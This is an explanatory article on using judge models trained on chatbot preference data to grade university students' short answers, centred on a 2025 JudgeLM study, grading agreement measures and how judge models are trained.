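# Judge models trained on chatbot preferences as academic graders: politeness, helpfulness and factual accuracy

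## Judge models, preference data and grading

Judge models are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to score or compare answers, usually from chatbots. The training examples often come from preference data, which show which of two answers to the same request a person or another model rated higher. It is natural to try a judge model on schoolwork because it will score almost any text, but this raises the question of whether a model trained to pick the better chatbot answer can also tell if a student's answer is right.

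Ramirez-Garcia, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of instruction-based LLMs' capabilities to score and judge text-input problems*, used a judge model called JudgeLM to grade university students' answers about computer science and got poor results. They attributed these partly to the model's fine-tuning, which they say leads it to favor clarity and proper vocabulary over factual accuracy. This may be true, but it combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that style, meaning everything about an answer's presentation from tone to grammar, affects the judge's scores at all. The second is that style outweighs correctness, which is a much stronger claim, since many human markers take off a point for sloppy writing but still fail a wrong answer. The third is that preference training is the cause. A judge could overrate a polished wrong answer simply because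 it lacks knowledge of the subject.

### Why chatbot developers wanted model judges

Researchers began using language models as judges because chatbots were hard to evaluate by other means. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed that users strongly preferred chatbots with conversational training to the raw models underneath them, but standard tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge, could not effectively distinguish the two. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer, so a simple program cannot mark it. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, did not help either. Human raters could do the job, but they were slow and expensive.

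"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether a language model could reproduce human preferences collected in two ways. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same kinds of comparison. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

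This is a good result, but it is agreement with a preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy, relevance and creativity are all combined in one overall verdict. In one of their experiments, a model's score from a judge more than doubled while its measured knowledge hardly changed. They fine-tuned a small raw model on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score, as given by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a little data can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the MT-Bench gain was surely deserved, since a raw model often fails to answer the question at all.

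### Three judging formats

Suppose an exam asks what characterises an algorithm with quadratic complexity. The right answer is that the number of steps grows with the square of the size of the input, so that twice the input means four times the work. Here are two invented replies:

- Answer A: "steps go up with n squared so double the list = 4x the work"
- Answer B: "Thank you for this thoughtful question. Quadratic complexity describes an algorithm whose running time doubles with every additional element in its input, making efficiency a vital consideration for developers."

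Answer A is scruffy and correct. Answer B is courteous and wrong, because it describes exponential growth, which is far faster.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The default prompt in Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It gives no weight for accuracy, so the judge has no rule for how much polish can make up for a false statement. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. On a deliberately hard set of pairs of near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the experimenters swapped the order.

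In **single-answer grading**, which resembles ordinary marking, the judge scores one answer on a fixed scale, 1 to 10 in the same study, using the same six considerations. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, that an answer that scores 5 on its own will not always beat one that scores 4 when the judge sees them together. GPT-4's single-answer grades and pairwise comparisons agreed on 97% of the MT-Bench votes in which neither produced a tie, but on only 70% when ties were included. Converting one format into the other therefore seems fairly safe for clear-cut cases but unreliable for close ones, which include most disputes about a grade boundary.

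**Reference-guided grading** gives the judge a correct answer to compare against, and it works with either of the other formats. The version that Zheng and colleagues wrote for mathematics also reduces the criteria to correctness and helpfulness, and tells the judge to begin by comparing each answer with the reference. They tested it on ten questions, each with the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced it to 3. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself in a separate step, so in at least some of the failures it could solve the problem alone but made errors once a wrong solution was in its input.

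### Three kinds of judge

GPT-4 in these experiments was a **prompted judge**, a general-purpose model instructed to judge but not trained for it. The same paper also describes an early **judge model**, a fine-tuned version of the small open chatbot Vicuna-13B. As a prompted judge, Vicuna-13B gave consistent verdicts at most 16.2% of the time and often failed to follow the required output format. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes to predict "A", "B" or "tie". Its consistency rose to 65.0%, and its agreement with human votes, excluding ties, reached 85.5%, close to GPT-4's 87%.

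Their motive was cost. *RevisEval* (2024) also mentions avoiding leaks of information to an outside company's service, which might matter even more to a university holding student work. Li and colleagues list thirty fine-tuned evaluators, some built to compare pairs of answers and others to score single answers. Their training labels come from people, from a stronger model (the teacher model) or from a mixture, so one can tell little from the name "judge model" about what a particular one has learned to reward.

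A **reward model** also learns from preference data, but its output is a single number. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), developers build one by adding an output layer to a language model so that it produces a continuous score directly, then use that score as a stand-in for human preference when they train chatbots. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such models take little compute to run and produce no explanation of why one answer is better than another. Papers differ on whether the term includes prompted judges. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts them as "generative" reward models, whereas *RightDiff* (2026) puts them in a separate category.

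The distinction matters because evidence about one kind does not automatically hold for the others. If a reward model gives higher scores to courteous answers, that suggests preference data can teach such a habit, but a judge model working from a reference answer may not share it. *RightDiff* describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts and attributes this to the lack of any structured evaluation procedure. Training as a judge cannot be the cause, since these models have had none, but preference training could be. Zheng and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots have often already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes them toward answers that people like. Comparing a prompted judge with a judge model can therefore isolate the effect of training for judging, but it doesn't show how much preference data influenced both.

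### What academic grading requires

Grading needs a fixed standard, usually a rubric (a written description of what earns each score), and a student's mark should not depend on who else sat the exam. Pairwise comparison has no such standard, so one of two wrong answers can still win.

A grader also has to credit correct content in any wording. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, describe how grading can fail when an answer shares words with the reference but states the wrong relation between them, or when it expresses the right idea with hardly any overlap. Answer B above uses textbook vocabulary but gets the one relation that matters wrong.

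The scores also have to separate strong work from weak work, and the reasons have to match the score. Suppose a grader gives Answer A three points out of four because it is "correct, but does not explain where the extra steps come from". A student can learn from that reason or dispute it. Another grader might give the same three points because the answer is "correct, but lacks a professional tone", which is no reason to deduct a point in a computer science exam. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, make the general point that two assessors can give the same mark while weighing entirely different evidence. Matching marks are therefore weak proof that a machine is grading the right thing.

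A judge model's errors matter less when ranking chatbots than when grading students. A developer averages scores over many questions, so a judge that errs at random will still rank the better chatbot first. In a classroom, each error affects an individual student's grade.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) cites a standard from educational measurement that a machine grader should agree with a human at least as closely as two humans agree with each other. Agreement between humans varies widely, and a single teacher's marks contain error. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on compulsory units in British psychology degrees, where the correlation between two markers' scores was as low as 0.47 in one unit and as high as 0.93 in another.

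### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is **agreement**, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. On a scale with many points, agreement depends heavily on how close two marks must be to count as the same. Corsi and colleagues used general-purpose models as prompted judges to mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On the Cambridge assignments in their test set, GPT-5.4 gave the identical mark in 32% of cases, a mark within three points in 49%, and the same degree class in 58.5%.

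**Mean absolute deviation (MAD)** is the average distance between the machine's scores and the human's, ignoring sign. Some papers call it mean absolute error. If m is the machine's score and h the human's for each of n answers, then

MAD = (1/n) × Σ|m − h|

**Root mean square error (RMSE)** squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ(m − h)²]

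It is never smaller than MAD, and a few large misses push it up quickly.

**Rank correlation** ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order. The usual version is Spearman's ρ. Rank the answers by each grader's scores, let d be the difference between an answer's two ranks, and, if there are no tied scores,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of scores put the work in the same order, 0 means no relation between the orders, and −1 means the reverse order. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) stresses that correlations measure association and can be high even when the scores are far apart.

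**Cohen's kappa** corrects plain agreement for luck. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each score, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance. Plain kappa counts a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss, so studies of grading mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each miss in proportion to the square of its size. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports the convention that values above 0.70 are acceptable for operational scoring and values above 0.80 are strong.

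These measures can give sharply conflicting results. In an invented example, a teacher scores five answers 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 out of 4. A flat grader gives every answer a 3, while a strict grader scores each answer one point below the teacher.

| Measure | Flat grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 0% |
| MAD | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| RMSE | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's ρ | undefined | 1.00 |
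| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The flat grader has a lower average error than the strict grader and much higher exact agreement with the teacher. Yet it gives the best and worst students the same mark, and its rank correlation is undefined because its scores don't put the students in any order. The strict grader never gives the right score, but its scores are always one point too low, so adding a point recovers the teacher's marks exactly. No such adjustment helps the flat grader, because its scores don't show which students did better.

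Real graders show a milder form of this. Corsi and colleagues combined their three models' marks in a weighted average, which was off by a mean of 5.2 points out of 100 at both Cambridge and Nottingham. Its rank correlation with the human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge and 0.48 at Nottingham. They also corrected the marks of Claude Opus 4.6, which had marked too low. Adding 3.9 points to each mark cut its average error from 7.39 to 6.71. Stretching its marks to match the human spread improved the weighted kappa but pushed the average error back up to 7.58, because it enlarged individual mistakes along with the real differences between students.

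## A case study: JudgeLM grades 110 student answers

The study in which Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues blamed politeness appeared in September 2025. The researchers, at the Universidad de Alcalá in Spain, wanted software that could mark short written answers and explain each mark to the student. They tested only small open models because they wanted the software to be cheap to run. Eleven students from engineering-related fields (four undergraduates, three master's students and four PhD students) each answered ten questions, which made 110 answers.

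The questions cover material from an online MIT course on Python programming. Most ask for a definition or a main idea, such as what a string is or what a search algorithm is for. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with about 8 billion parameters, helped to write the questions and reference answers, and a human evaluator selected and checked them. Llama-3.1-8B was later one of the graders, and it may have had a slight advantage because it was comparing students' work with references it had helped to write.

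The evaluator scored all 110 answers from 0 to 4, using the reference answers and the course material. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that there was no second marker, and say they did not expect the models to replicate one person's marks. Still, every error figure in the study measures distance from that person's marks, and markers differ. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied a computer vision exam that 570 students took and that pairs of graders marked independently. The two graders' totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, ranging from 0.85 for the pair that agreed most to 3.55 for the pair that agreed least. With only one marker, it's impossible to tell whether a model that differs by a point has made a mistake or disagreed as another human marker might.

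### The five grading methods

JudgeLM is the only judge model in the study. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) made it by fine-tuning open chatbots on pairs of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues used the smallest version, which has 7 billion parameters.

JudgeLM scores answers in pairs, so grading a single answer takes a workaround. The reference answer goes into the prompt as the first of two answers, with full marks already filled in. The model then continues the text by scoring the second answer, the one being graded. This method came from the developers, one of whom confirmed on the *JudgeLM* discussion page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that grading a single answer always requires a reference entered in this way.

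Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues adapted the method to grade schoolwork. In their prompt, they present the reference answer as the work of "Student 1", give it a 4, and ask the model to score "Student 2". They ask it to rate factuality, relevance, accuracy and level of detail from 0 to 4.

The researchers ran the other four methods on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (DeepSeek from here on), neither of which had been trained as a judge. DeepSeek is a Llama model of the same size, trained further to reason step by step.

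Reference Aided Evaluation gives the model the lesson content, the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and a five-level rubric. A 0 is for nonsense or an unrelated answer, a 1 for serious misconceptions, a 2 for partial understanding, a 3 for a complete and correct answer, and a 4 for a thorough one with some nuanced analysis. Under the prompt, the model must judge only content, not structure or grammar, and an answer need not match the reference to earn a 4.

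No Reference Evaluation uses the same prompt without the reference answer.

Additive Evaluation replaces the rubric with three yes-or-no criteria. An answer gets two points if it is factually correct, one if it is clear and uses vocabulary related to the topic, and one if it includes some explanation or context.

In Adaptive Evaluation, the model first writes a rubric specific to the question, based on the lesson content and the reference answer, and then grades with that rubric.

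JudgeLM differed from the other graders in its prompt as well as its training. It received no lesson content or description of what each score meant, only the statement that higher was better. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues explain that they left out the rest because JudgeLM can take in only 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text). This limit is a good reason to omit the lesson but a weaker reason to omit the rubric, which is about 80 words long and would probably have fitted alongside the shorter answers.

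### JudgeLM's marks

JudgeLM could not process 37 of the 110 answers because, according to Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues, the prompt, reference answer and student answer together exceeded the token limit. Leaving a third of the answers unmarked would be enough on its own to rule out JudgeLM for a university.

It is a little odd that so many answers were too long. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the limit is roughly 1,500 words. The instructions in the prompt take up fewer than 200, and the longest student answer quoted in the study has about 50. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues don't report the lengths of the rest, so it's unclear whether a third of the answers ran to a thousand words or something else used up the space. If length was the cause, the 73 answers that JudgeLM graded are the shorter ones, not a random sample.

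Of those 73 answers, 65 received a 3. The study's published averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) allow only one set of counts for the remaining scores:

| Score | Human evaluator, 110 answers | JudgeLM, 73 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 31 | 65 |
| 4 | 32 | 1 |

JudgeLM's average score was 2.82, compared with 2.64 for the human grader. No other method came as close, and most were far stricter. On averages alone, JudgeLM appears to be the best-calibrated grader in the study.

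The same thing happens with much newer models. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 models with human raters on essays and found that all of them squeezed their scores towards the middle, even Kimi-K2.6, whose average score was within 0.01 of the human average. Across the models, essays that humans scored 6 received an average of 4.00, and those they scored 1 received 2.15. To catch this, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares the standard deviation of a model's scores with that of the human scores. JudgeLM's standard deviation was 0.65, against 1.17 for the evaluator. The 0.65 understates how uniform JudgeLM's marks were, because a few 0s and 1s raise it.

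### The quadratic-complexity answer

Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues illustrate JudgeLM's grading with a question about the primary characteristic of an algorithm with quadratic complexity. The reference answer is nested loops, which can lead to n squared operations for an input of size n. The student wrote that the complexity "scales quadratically" for an input n and that it is higher for larger inputs.

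The human evaluator gave this answer a 1, and JudgeLM gave it a 3. The evaluator reasoned that calling quadratic complexity quadratic adds nothing, and that complexity also rises with n for algorithms that are not quadratic.

JudgeLM's explanation wrongly treats the reference as a second student's work. It states that both students gave correct answers but neither used the term "quadratic complexity", which appears in the first few words of the student's answer. It then credits both with identifying that the algorithm performs n squared operations, which is a generous reading of "scales quadratically". It ends by giving both answers a 3, although the prompt had already assigned the reference a 4.

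This is poor grading, but it isn't an example of politeness outweighing factual accuracy. The student's answer is circular, but everything in it is true. It is not polite or especially well written, and JudgeLM's explanation doesn't mention courtesy or tone. The vocabulary half of the authors' account has some support, since the explanation gives a missing technical term as a reason to deduct marks. But the term was in the answer, and a judge that really rewarded vocabulary would have detected it.

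Another marker could also reasonably have given this student a 2 instead of the evaluator's 1, which would have halved JudgeLM's error. On the rubric that Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues gave to the other models, a 1 means that the answer "is factually wrong", and a 2 covers an incomplete answer that shows partial understanding.

### A grader that always answers 3

Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues did not compute error figures for JudgeLM, because they considered 73 marks too few for a comparison. For the other eight combinations of method and model they report two measures of average error, MAD and RMSE. Llama with Reference Aided Evaluation came first on both, with a MAD of 0.945 and an RMSE of 1.214, and on this basis they recommend it. (The abstract of Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues says "median" absolute deviation, but the body says "mean", and the mean must be right. Whole-number scores differ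 by whole numbers, so the median over 110 answers could not be 0.945.)

Because JudgeLM gave a run of 3s, it is worth comparing with the flat grader from the earlier example, which gives everyone a 3. The study did not make this comparison, so the calculation below uses its published figures to work out how well the flat grader would have done on the same 110 answers.

The human evaluator gave 32 fours and 31 threes, and all 110 scores add up to 290. The fours account for 128 points and the threes for 93, which leaves 69 points for the other 47 answers. A grader that always answers 3 is one point too low on each of the 32 fours and exactly right on the 31 threes. On the other 47 answers it awards 141 points where the human awarded 69, so it is 72 points too high in total. Therefore

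MAD = (32 + 72) / 110 = 104 / 110 = 0.945

This equals the best result in the study. For the RMSE, the 47 lower scores consist of 5 zeros, 15 ones and 27 twos, so

RMSE = √[(5×9 + 15×4 + 27×1 + 32×1) / 110] = √(164 / 110) = 1.221

Llama's root mean squared error of 1.214 corresponds to a total squared error of 162 over the 110 answers. The recommended method's total squared error was two points lower than that of a baseline that assigns grades without reading anything.

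The other seven combinations did worse than the constant 3, most by a wide margin. The last column of this table is also a new calculation, explained below.

| Grader | Average score | Standard deviation | MAD | RMSE | Correlation with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 2.64 | 1.17 | – | – | – |
| Always 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.945 | 1.221 | undefined |
| Llama, Reference Aided | 1.82 | 0.94 | 0.945 | 1.214 | 0.66 |
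| Llama, No Reference | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.236 | 1.555 | 0.54 |
| Llama, Adaptive | 1.38 | 0.84 | 1.273 | 1.595 | 0.56 |
| Llama, Additive | 1.01 | 0.44 | 1.682 | 1.966 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek, Reference Aided | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.600 | 1.944 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, No Reference | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.818 | 2.119 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, Adaptive | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.809 | 2.065 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek, Additive | 0.22 | 0.88 | 2.564 | 2.828 | −0.01 |
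| JudgeLM (73 answers) | 2.82 | 0.65 | not reported | not reported | unknown |

The MAD column mostly measures generosity. All eight combinations were stricter than the human, and ranking them from most to least generous gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest MAD, except for two DeepSeek methods with nearly identical averages. Llama without a reference answer, for example, scored 1.18 points below the human on average and had a MAD of 1.24, so nearly all of its measured error was strictness.

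JudgeLM would probably have done well on the same measure. Its 73 marks differ from a row of 3s by only 15 points in total, so its MAD on those answers must be within 0.21 of the always-3 grader's. If the 73 answers resemble the full set, JudgeLM's MAD was between 0.74 and 1.15, which is better than seven of the eight combinations in the table. JudgeLM, the worst grader in the study, would then have ranked first or second by the study's own measure.

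JudgeLM lacked discrimination, the ability to tell a strong answer from a weak one. A 3 was often close to the right mark because the evaluator gave many 3s and 4s, but a student who received a 3 from JudgeLM learned almost nothing from it. MAD does not detect this problem, just as it did not with the flat grader. Habibullah and colleagues had the same difficulty when they told models to grade harshly. GLM-4-32B gave 273 of 570 students a zero on the first question, while Gemma-3-27B gave nobody a zero on it but had the larger average error. The researchers ended up classifying failures by the spread of marks and the number of zeros, as well as by average error.

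Correlation does detect it. The published figures are enough to recover Pearson's correlation, which resembles the rank correlation described earlier but uses the scores themselves instead of their order. If s and t are the standard deviations of the model's and the human's scores and b is the difference between their averages, then

r = (s² + t² + b² − RMSE²) / (2st)

(Both standard deviations here divide by n. The published ones divide by n − 1, which barely changes the result.) For Llama with Reference Aided Evaluation, r is 0.66. So the paper's preferred method was the best of the eight, though the published error figures don't show why. It gave better answers higher marks, but its marks were consistently too low. Adding one point to each mark would cut its RMSE from 1.21 to 0.91 or less. The always-3 grader would still have an RMSE of 1.17 if it gave every answer the human average of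 2.64.

Correlation also weakens the study's conclusion that a reference answer is necessary for fair grading. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues base this conclusion on both models having lower errors with a reference than without one. For Llama, the correlation supports this, rising from 0.54 to 0.66 with a reference. For DeepSeek, it barely changes (0.37 without a reference, 0.36 with one), which suggests that the reference made DeepSeek more generous but no better at telling answers apart. With a sample of only eleven students, differences of a few hundredths in this column are not meaningful. The −0.01 for DeepSeek's Additive Evaluation is hard to dismiss, though, because DeepSeek failed 103 of the 110 answers on all three criteria, and the few it passed were no better, by the human's marks, than the ones it failed.

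### What the authors say went wrong

In the results, Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues support their claim about clarity and vocabulary by arguing that JudgeLM's fine-tuning prioritises helpfulness, which is not necessarily correctness. They bring up politeness in the discussion, where they say that because developers fine-tuned JudgeLM to evaluate chatbots, "characteristics like proper vocabulary and politeness are rewarded instead of factuality or reasoning".

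That sentence is part of one of two explanations that they introduce as hypotheses, although it reads like a finding. The other explanation is the change of scoring scale, which they consider less important. The abstract doesn't mention politeness, and attributes the poor results to JudgeLM's limitations.

The study doesn't test the claim. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues did not rate the answers for politeness, count their technical terms, or reword any answer to see if its score changed. They mention that the students' English varied, so they could have made a rough check by comparing JudgeLM's marks with the quality of the writing. They suspect a similar bias in Llama and DeepSeek, whose marks spelling and phrasing may have affected despite instructions to ignore them, but they didn't test that either.

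JudgeLM's marks don't fit the hypothesis well. If vocabulary and clarity drove its scores, answers from eleven people with different levels of English and different amounts of training should have received different scores, but 89% got the same one. A grader that hardly varies its marks can't be rewarding good style much more than good content. Exam answers contain few pleasantries, so a judge that scored only politeness might also give them all the same mark. In that case, these 110 answers could never have shown whether politeness matters.

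The prompt is another complication, because Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues changed it. The original JudgeLM template lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. They replaced "helpfulness" with "factuality", which removed the criterion most closely tied to chatbots and added the quality they say JudgeLM neglects. JudgeLM may neglect it because its training was so strong that the changed instruction had no effect, which is roughly what they believe, but a model too weak to check facts would produce the same result. They would have needed to run the original template as well to find out whether the wording had any effect, and they report only the adapted one.

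Presentation clearly earned marks in one part of the study, where the grader was Llama, not JudgeLM. Under Additive Evaluation, Llama judged only 4 of the 110 answers factually correct, although the human evaluator had given 63 of them a 3 or a 4. It awarded the point for clarity and topic vocabulary to 76 answers, so presentation accounted for 76 of the 111 points it gave, and factual correctness for 8. Llama, which had no training as a judge, gave the rubric's vocabulary point freely but judged poorly on the harder question of whether an answer was true.

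### Other explanations for JudgeLM's results

The change of scale could explain much of the clustering of scores at 3. JudgeLM was trained to score from 1 to 10, but the adapted prompt used a scale of 0 to 4. In Zhu and colleagues' single-answer example, the reference has a 10, and JudgeLM gives a 7 to an answer that is right but less detailed. Converted to the 0–4 scale, a 7 is about 2.7 and an 8 is about 3.1, so both round to 3. If JudgeLM usually rates a passable answer somewhat below the reference, the shorter scale leaves few scores besides 3 for such answers. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues could have checked this easily by keeping the original scale and converting the scores afterwards.

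The pre-filled 4 probably made this worse. It gives JudgeLM a number to start from and turns grading into a comparison between the student's answer and a reference answer. In the quadratic-complexity example, JudgeLM marked the reference as though it were another student's work. Zhu and colleagues found that JudgeLM tends to prefer whichever answer comes first, although their training methods reduced this. The student's answer always came second, so such a preference would lower students' marks without separating good answers from bad ones.

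JudgeLM also had no course material or rubric. It had a reference answer showing what was correct, but no instruction that a circular answer deserved a 1. The human evaluator had the course material, and the prompts for Llama and DeepSeek included it. But more context did not always help. One student correctly answered that adding up the digits of a number n takes O(log10(n)) steps, which is proportional to the number of digits. The human gave this a 4. Llama, grading from the lesson content without a reference answer, gave it a 0 and wrote that the student was discussing a function that finds cube roots.

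That error suggests the simplest explanation, that small models are bad at grading. DeepSeek gave the same answer a 1 and then worked out in its explanation that the right answer was O(log10(n)). Under Additive Evaluation, Llama described the student's understanding as complete and correct but marked the answer "not correct". These mistakes are at least as bad as JudgeLM's score of 3 for a circular answer, and judge training can't have caused them.

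JudgeLM was probably the weakest of the three models even before it was trained as a judge. It is about the same size as the other two, but it started from Vicuna, which dates from early 2023. When Zhu and colleagues built the 7-billion-parameter judge on the newer LLaMA2-chat instead, its agreement with GPT-4 on chatbot answers rose from 84.1% to 86.6% with reference answers supplied. The largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, reached 89.3%. These figures measure agreement on chatbot answers, so they don't show how much better a larger JudgeLM would grade students, but Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues expect larger models to do better.

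Prompt wording may matter as much as the choice of model. Habibullah and colleagues found that the same Llama-3.1-8B graded their exam passably with a neutral prompt. When they told it to be a harsh teaching assistant and never to give partial credit for code that did not run, it gave the students an average of 0 out of 35. JudgeLM was tested here with only one prompt, so different wording might have changed its results.

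Giving JudgeLM's prompt to Llama-3.1-8B would help show why JudgeLM gave nearly everyone a 3. If Llama did the same, the prompt would be mainly at fault. If Llama's marks spread out, JudgeLM itself would be the more likely cause, but the test couldn't separate the effect of its training from that of its age. Giving the prompt to Vicuna, the model JudgeLM started from, would isolate the effect of training, but it is less practical because Vicuna may not be able to do the task. When Zhu and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna to judge pairs of answers, it failed to output a pair of scores for 77% of the questions.

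## How a chatbot judge acquires its criteria

Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues attributed JudgeLM's marks to its training but did not examine that training. JudgeLM's developers published their data, prompts and settings, and the instructions never mention politeness. JudgeLM may still have learned to favor politeness, because a model can learn a preference that nobody wrote down.

### JudgeLM's training data

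Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on 100,000 requests from four public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and kept another 5,000 for validation. In the validation set, writing and recommendations account for 22% of the requests, science and mathematics for 13%, and coding for 4%. The training set covers the same categories, so it probably included some questions like those in a computer science exam, but not many.

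The candidate answers came from 11 open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, and from the reference answer supplied with each request. Each comparison used two answers drawn at random from this pool. In one example, the question is how many albums a band with two albums would have made if it had made two more. One answer is "4", and the other is an unfinished sentence, "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". In the published judgement, the "4" scores 10 out of 10 and the fragment scores 1. This is some evidence against the politeness theory, since the winning answer is blunt. But the losing answer was both badly written and useless, and a judge that often sees those two faults together may learn to treat one as a sign of the other.

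GPT-4, the teacher model, gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10 and explained its reasons. The prompt lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" as the qualities to rate, but it doesn't define or weight them. It states that higher scores are better but doesn't describe what a 6 looks like. GPT-4 judged the pairs of answers once with a reference answer and once without, and Zhu and colleagues report that its scores differed for most pairs. The training labels therefore depended on whether GPT-4 had a reference answer, as well as on the answers being judged.

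GPT-4, rather than human voters, labelled JudgeLM's 100,000 training examples. Zhu and colleagues rechecked and re-annotated the 5,000 validation examples by hand, but anything JudgeLM learned about human taste from the training examples came through GPT-4.

### Scores first, reasons second

The developers fine-tuned Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Each training example contains the request, the two answers and sometimes a reference answer. The target output is a line with GPT-4's two scores, followed by its explanation. Training adjusts the model to make each token of that output more probable. If GPT-4 wrote an 8, training penalizes probability placed on a 7 as much as probability placed on a 2.

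Zhu and colleagues added copies of the training examples with the two answers swapped, so that position would predict the scores less well. They also supplied reference answers to make up for gaps in the model's knowledge, but left them out at random because a judge trained only with references did worse without them, and vice versa.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanations so that it can save time by skipping the explanations. Eight processors can score 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes without explanations, or 50 minutes with them. In a small trial, putting the explanation first barely changed agreement with GPT-4 (75.5% instead of 75.9%), but it reduced the judge's bias toward the first answer.

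JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, and this order affects how much one can learn from the explanation. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request to categorise four flowers. One answer sorts them into shrubs, annuals and perennials, while the other only repeats the list. A version of JudgeLM trained without the reversed copies gave an 8 to whichever answer came first and a 6 to the other. When the repeated list came first, the explanation described it as "concise and accurate" and listed the sorted answer's uncommon categories as a fault. When the sorted answer came first, the explanation cited its accuracy and detail as strengths. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model produces reasons to make its scores look reasonable. This weakens the one piece of support for the vocabulary theory in the quadratic-complexity case, where JudgeLM cited a missing technical term only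 after it had written the 3.

### Other judge models

Developers of other judge models chose different training data. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to label 300,000 pairs of answers from five models of similar size. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to train a judge called Auto-J, mostly on pairs of answers that people had already voted on. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) reused data from an earlier judge, *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), for which GPT-4 wrote five answers to each request, one to match each score from 1 to 5.

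| Judge model | Source of the labels | Criteria behind the labels | Criteria in the judge's own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail | The same four |
| PandaLM | GPT-3.5 | Correctness, conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality, following instructions | None |
| Auto-J | GPT-4, with pairs kept only if its verdict matched the human vote | 332 criteria covering 58 kinds of request | None |
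| Prometheus 2 | The scores that GPT-4 wrote each answer to fit | 1,000 rubrics | The relevant rubric |

PandaLM fits Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues' description much better than JudgeLM does. Its developers wanted a judge that looked beyond correctness, and they named formality among the qualities it should emphasise. Users could not learn this from PandaLM's prompt, which contains only instructions to evaluate two responses and write a reference answer. Wang and colleagues also removed examples from the human-labelled test set when annotators disagreed strongly, explaining that these required additional knowledge or information that was hard to obtain. This left about 1,000 of the original 2,500 examples and excluded many of the cases that matter most in grading.

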